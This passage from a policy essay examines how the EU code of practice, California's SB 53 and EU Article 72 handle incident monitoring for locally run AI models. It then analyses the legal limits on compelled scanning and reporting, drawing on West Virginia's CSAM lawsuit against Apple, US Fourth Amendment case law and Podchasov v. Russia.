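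The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets out how developers who sign it can meet the systemic-risk duties. Its examples of monitoring after release include privacy-preserving logging and analysis of inputs and outputs, but a developer can choose other methods, several of which work for open weights. The developer can collect feedback, offer anonymous reporting channels, pay people who find faults, and watch software repositories and public forums. To find serious incidents, it can also look through news and police reports, social media and research papers. The code lets developers stop protecting a model's weights from theft once they have published them, but it has no similar exemption from monitoring.

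California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include injuries caused by stolen weights or by loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fake bank notice and the missing "not" fall well outside this definition. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services.

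A developer that cannot see local use can still formally comply with all of these rules. The deadlines run from when the developer learns of an incident, and neither the code nor SB 53 requires it to receive data from people's devices. This gives developers a reason not to look too hard for incidents, since the fewer they discover, the fewer they have to report. The code limits that incentive by expecting developers to search public sources. Article 72 goes further by requiring providers to collect data actively, so the provider of an on-device recruitment tool could hardly comply by doing nothing. It could gather information from the employers who use the tool, or collect noisy totals, without reading any applicant's file.

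### Legal limits on reporting to the police

On 19 February 2026, West Virginia sued Apple over child abuse images in iCloud. The complaint alleges that Apple put privacy ahead of children's safety by extending end-to-end encryption and abandoning tools that could have found the images (Washington Examiner, *Apple iCloud accused of failing to stop ‘child porn’*, 2026). The state's attorney general, JB McCuskey, wants Apple to "report these images" (MacRumors, *Apple Sued by West Virginia for Allegedly Allowing CSAM Distribution Through iCloud*, 2026).

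McCuskey's office compares the 267 reports Apple made to NCMEC in 2023 with 1.47 million from Google and more than 30.6 million from Meta. The comparison is weak evidence of how many child sexual abuse images each company holds. Federal law requires companies to report the images they know about but does not require them to search, so a company that searches less will report less.

That distinction could defeat the purpose of the lawsuit. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, but not searches that a company makes for its own reasons. In an argument quoted in Techdirt's *The EU Killed Voluntary CSAM Scanning*, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford explains what would change if a legislature, an official or a court forced a company to scan:

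1. The company would become an agent of the government for the purposes of the search.
2. The search would then need a warrant, which a cloud company has no power to obtain.
3. Courts would probably exclude the images it found, along with any evidence the police gathered by following them up.
4. Without the images, prosecutors would struggle to convict.

Techdirt is predicting how courts would respond, and it is a firm critic of the lawsuit. But judges already look closely at the boundary between private and government searches. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that an investigator needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched with known abuse material, because no Google employee had looked at them first.

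The case has not yet reached that question. Apple tried to move it to federal court, arguing that its reports to NCMEC meant it was acting under a federal officer. A federal judge disagreed and sent the case back to state court, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *West Virginia lawsuit against Apple for allowing child sexual abuse materials*, and Apple filed notice that it would appeal. BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported on 14 July that the case was still going on. A different suit over abuse images in iCloud had just failed under Section 230, which protects online services from liability for what their users post.

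The same reasoning would apply to an American law that ordered phone makers to search requests to a local model and report dangerous ones. A vendor that chose to report users would avoid the problem, but the police would depend on its goodwill. A law that required only noisy totals would raise fewer problems over evidence, because a prosecutor could not use a noisy count against anyone.

In Europe, the main obstacle is the right to private life. Russia's security service had ordered Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six people suspected of terrorism. Telegram replied that it could not do so without creating a weakness for every user. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (February 2024), the court ruled that it was disproportionate to require decryption of end-to-end encrypted messages when this would weaken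 encryption for everyone. It also objected to Russian rules that made companies store all users' messages and gave the security services access without adequate safeguards.

The judgment does not settle whether a state may require client-side scanning. The court objected to exposing everyone to reach a few suspects, and a compulsory detector that reported from every phone would have a similar effect, although supporters can argue that a scanner does not affect the encryption keys. The European Convention on Human Rights binds governments, so it limits what a state may order more directly than what a vendor may choose to do, but EU data-protection law also restricts vendors.
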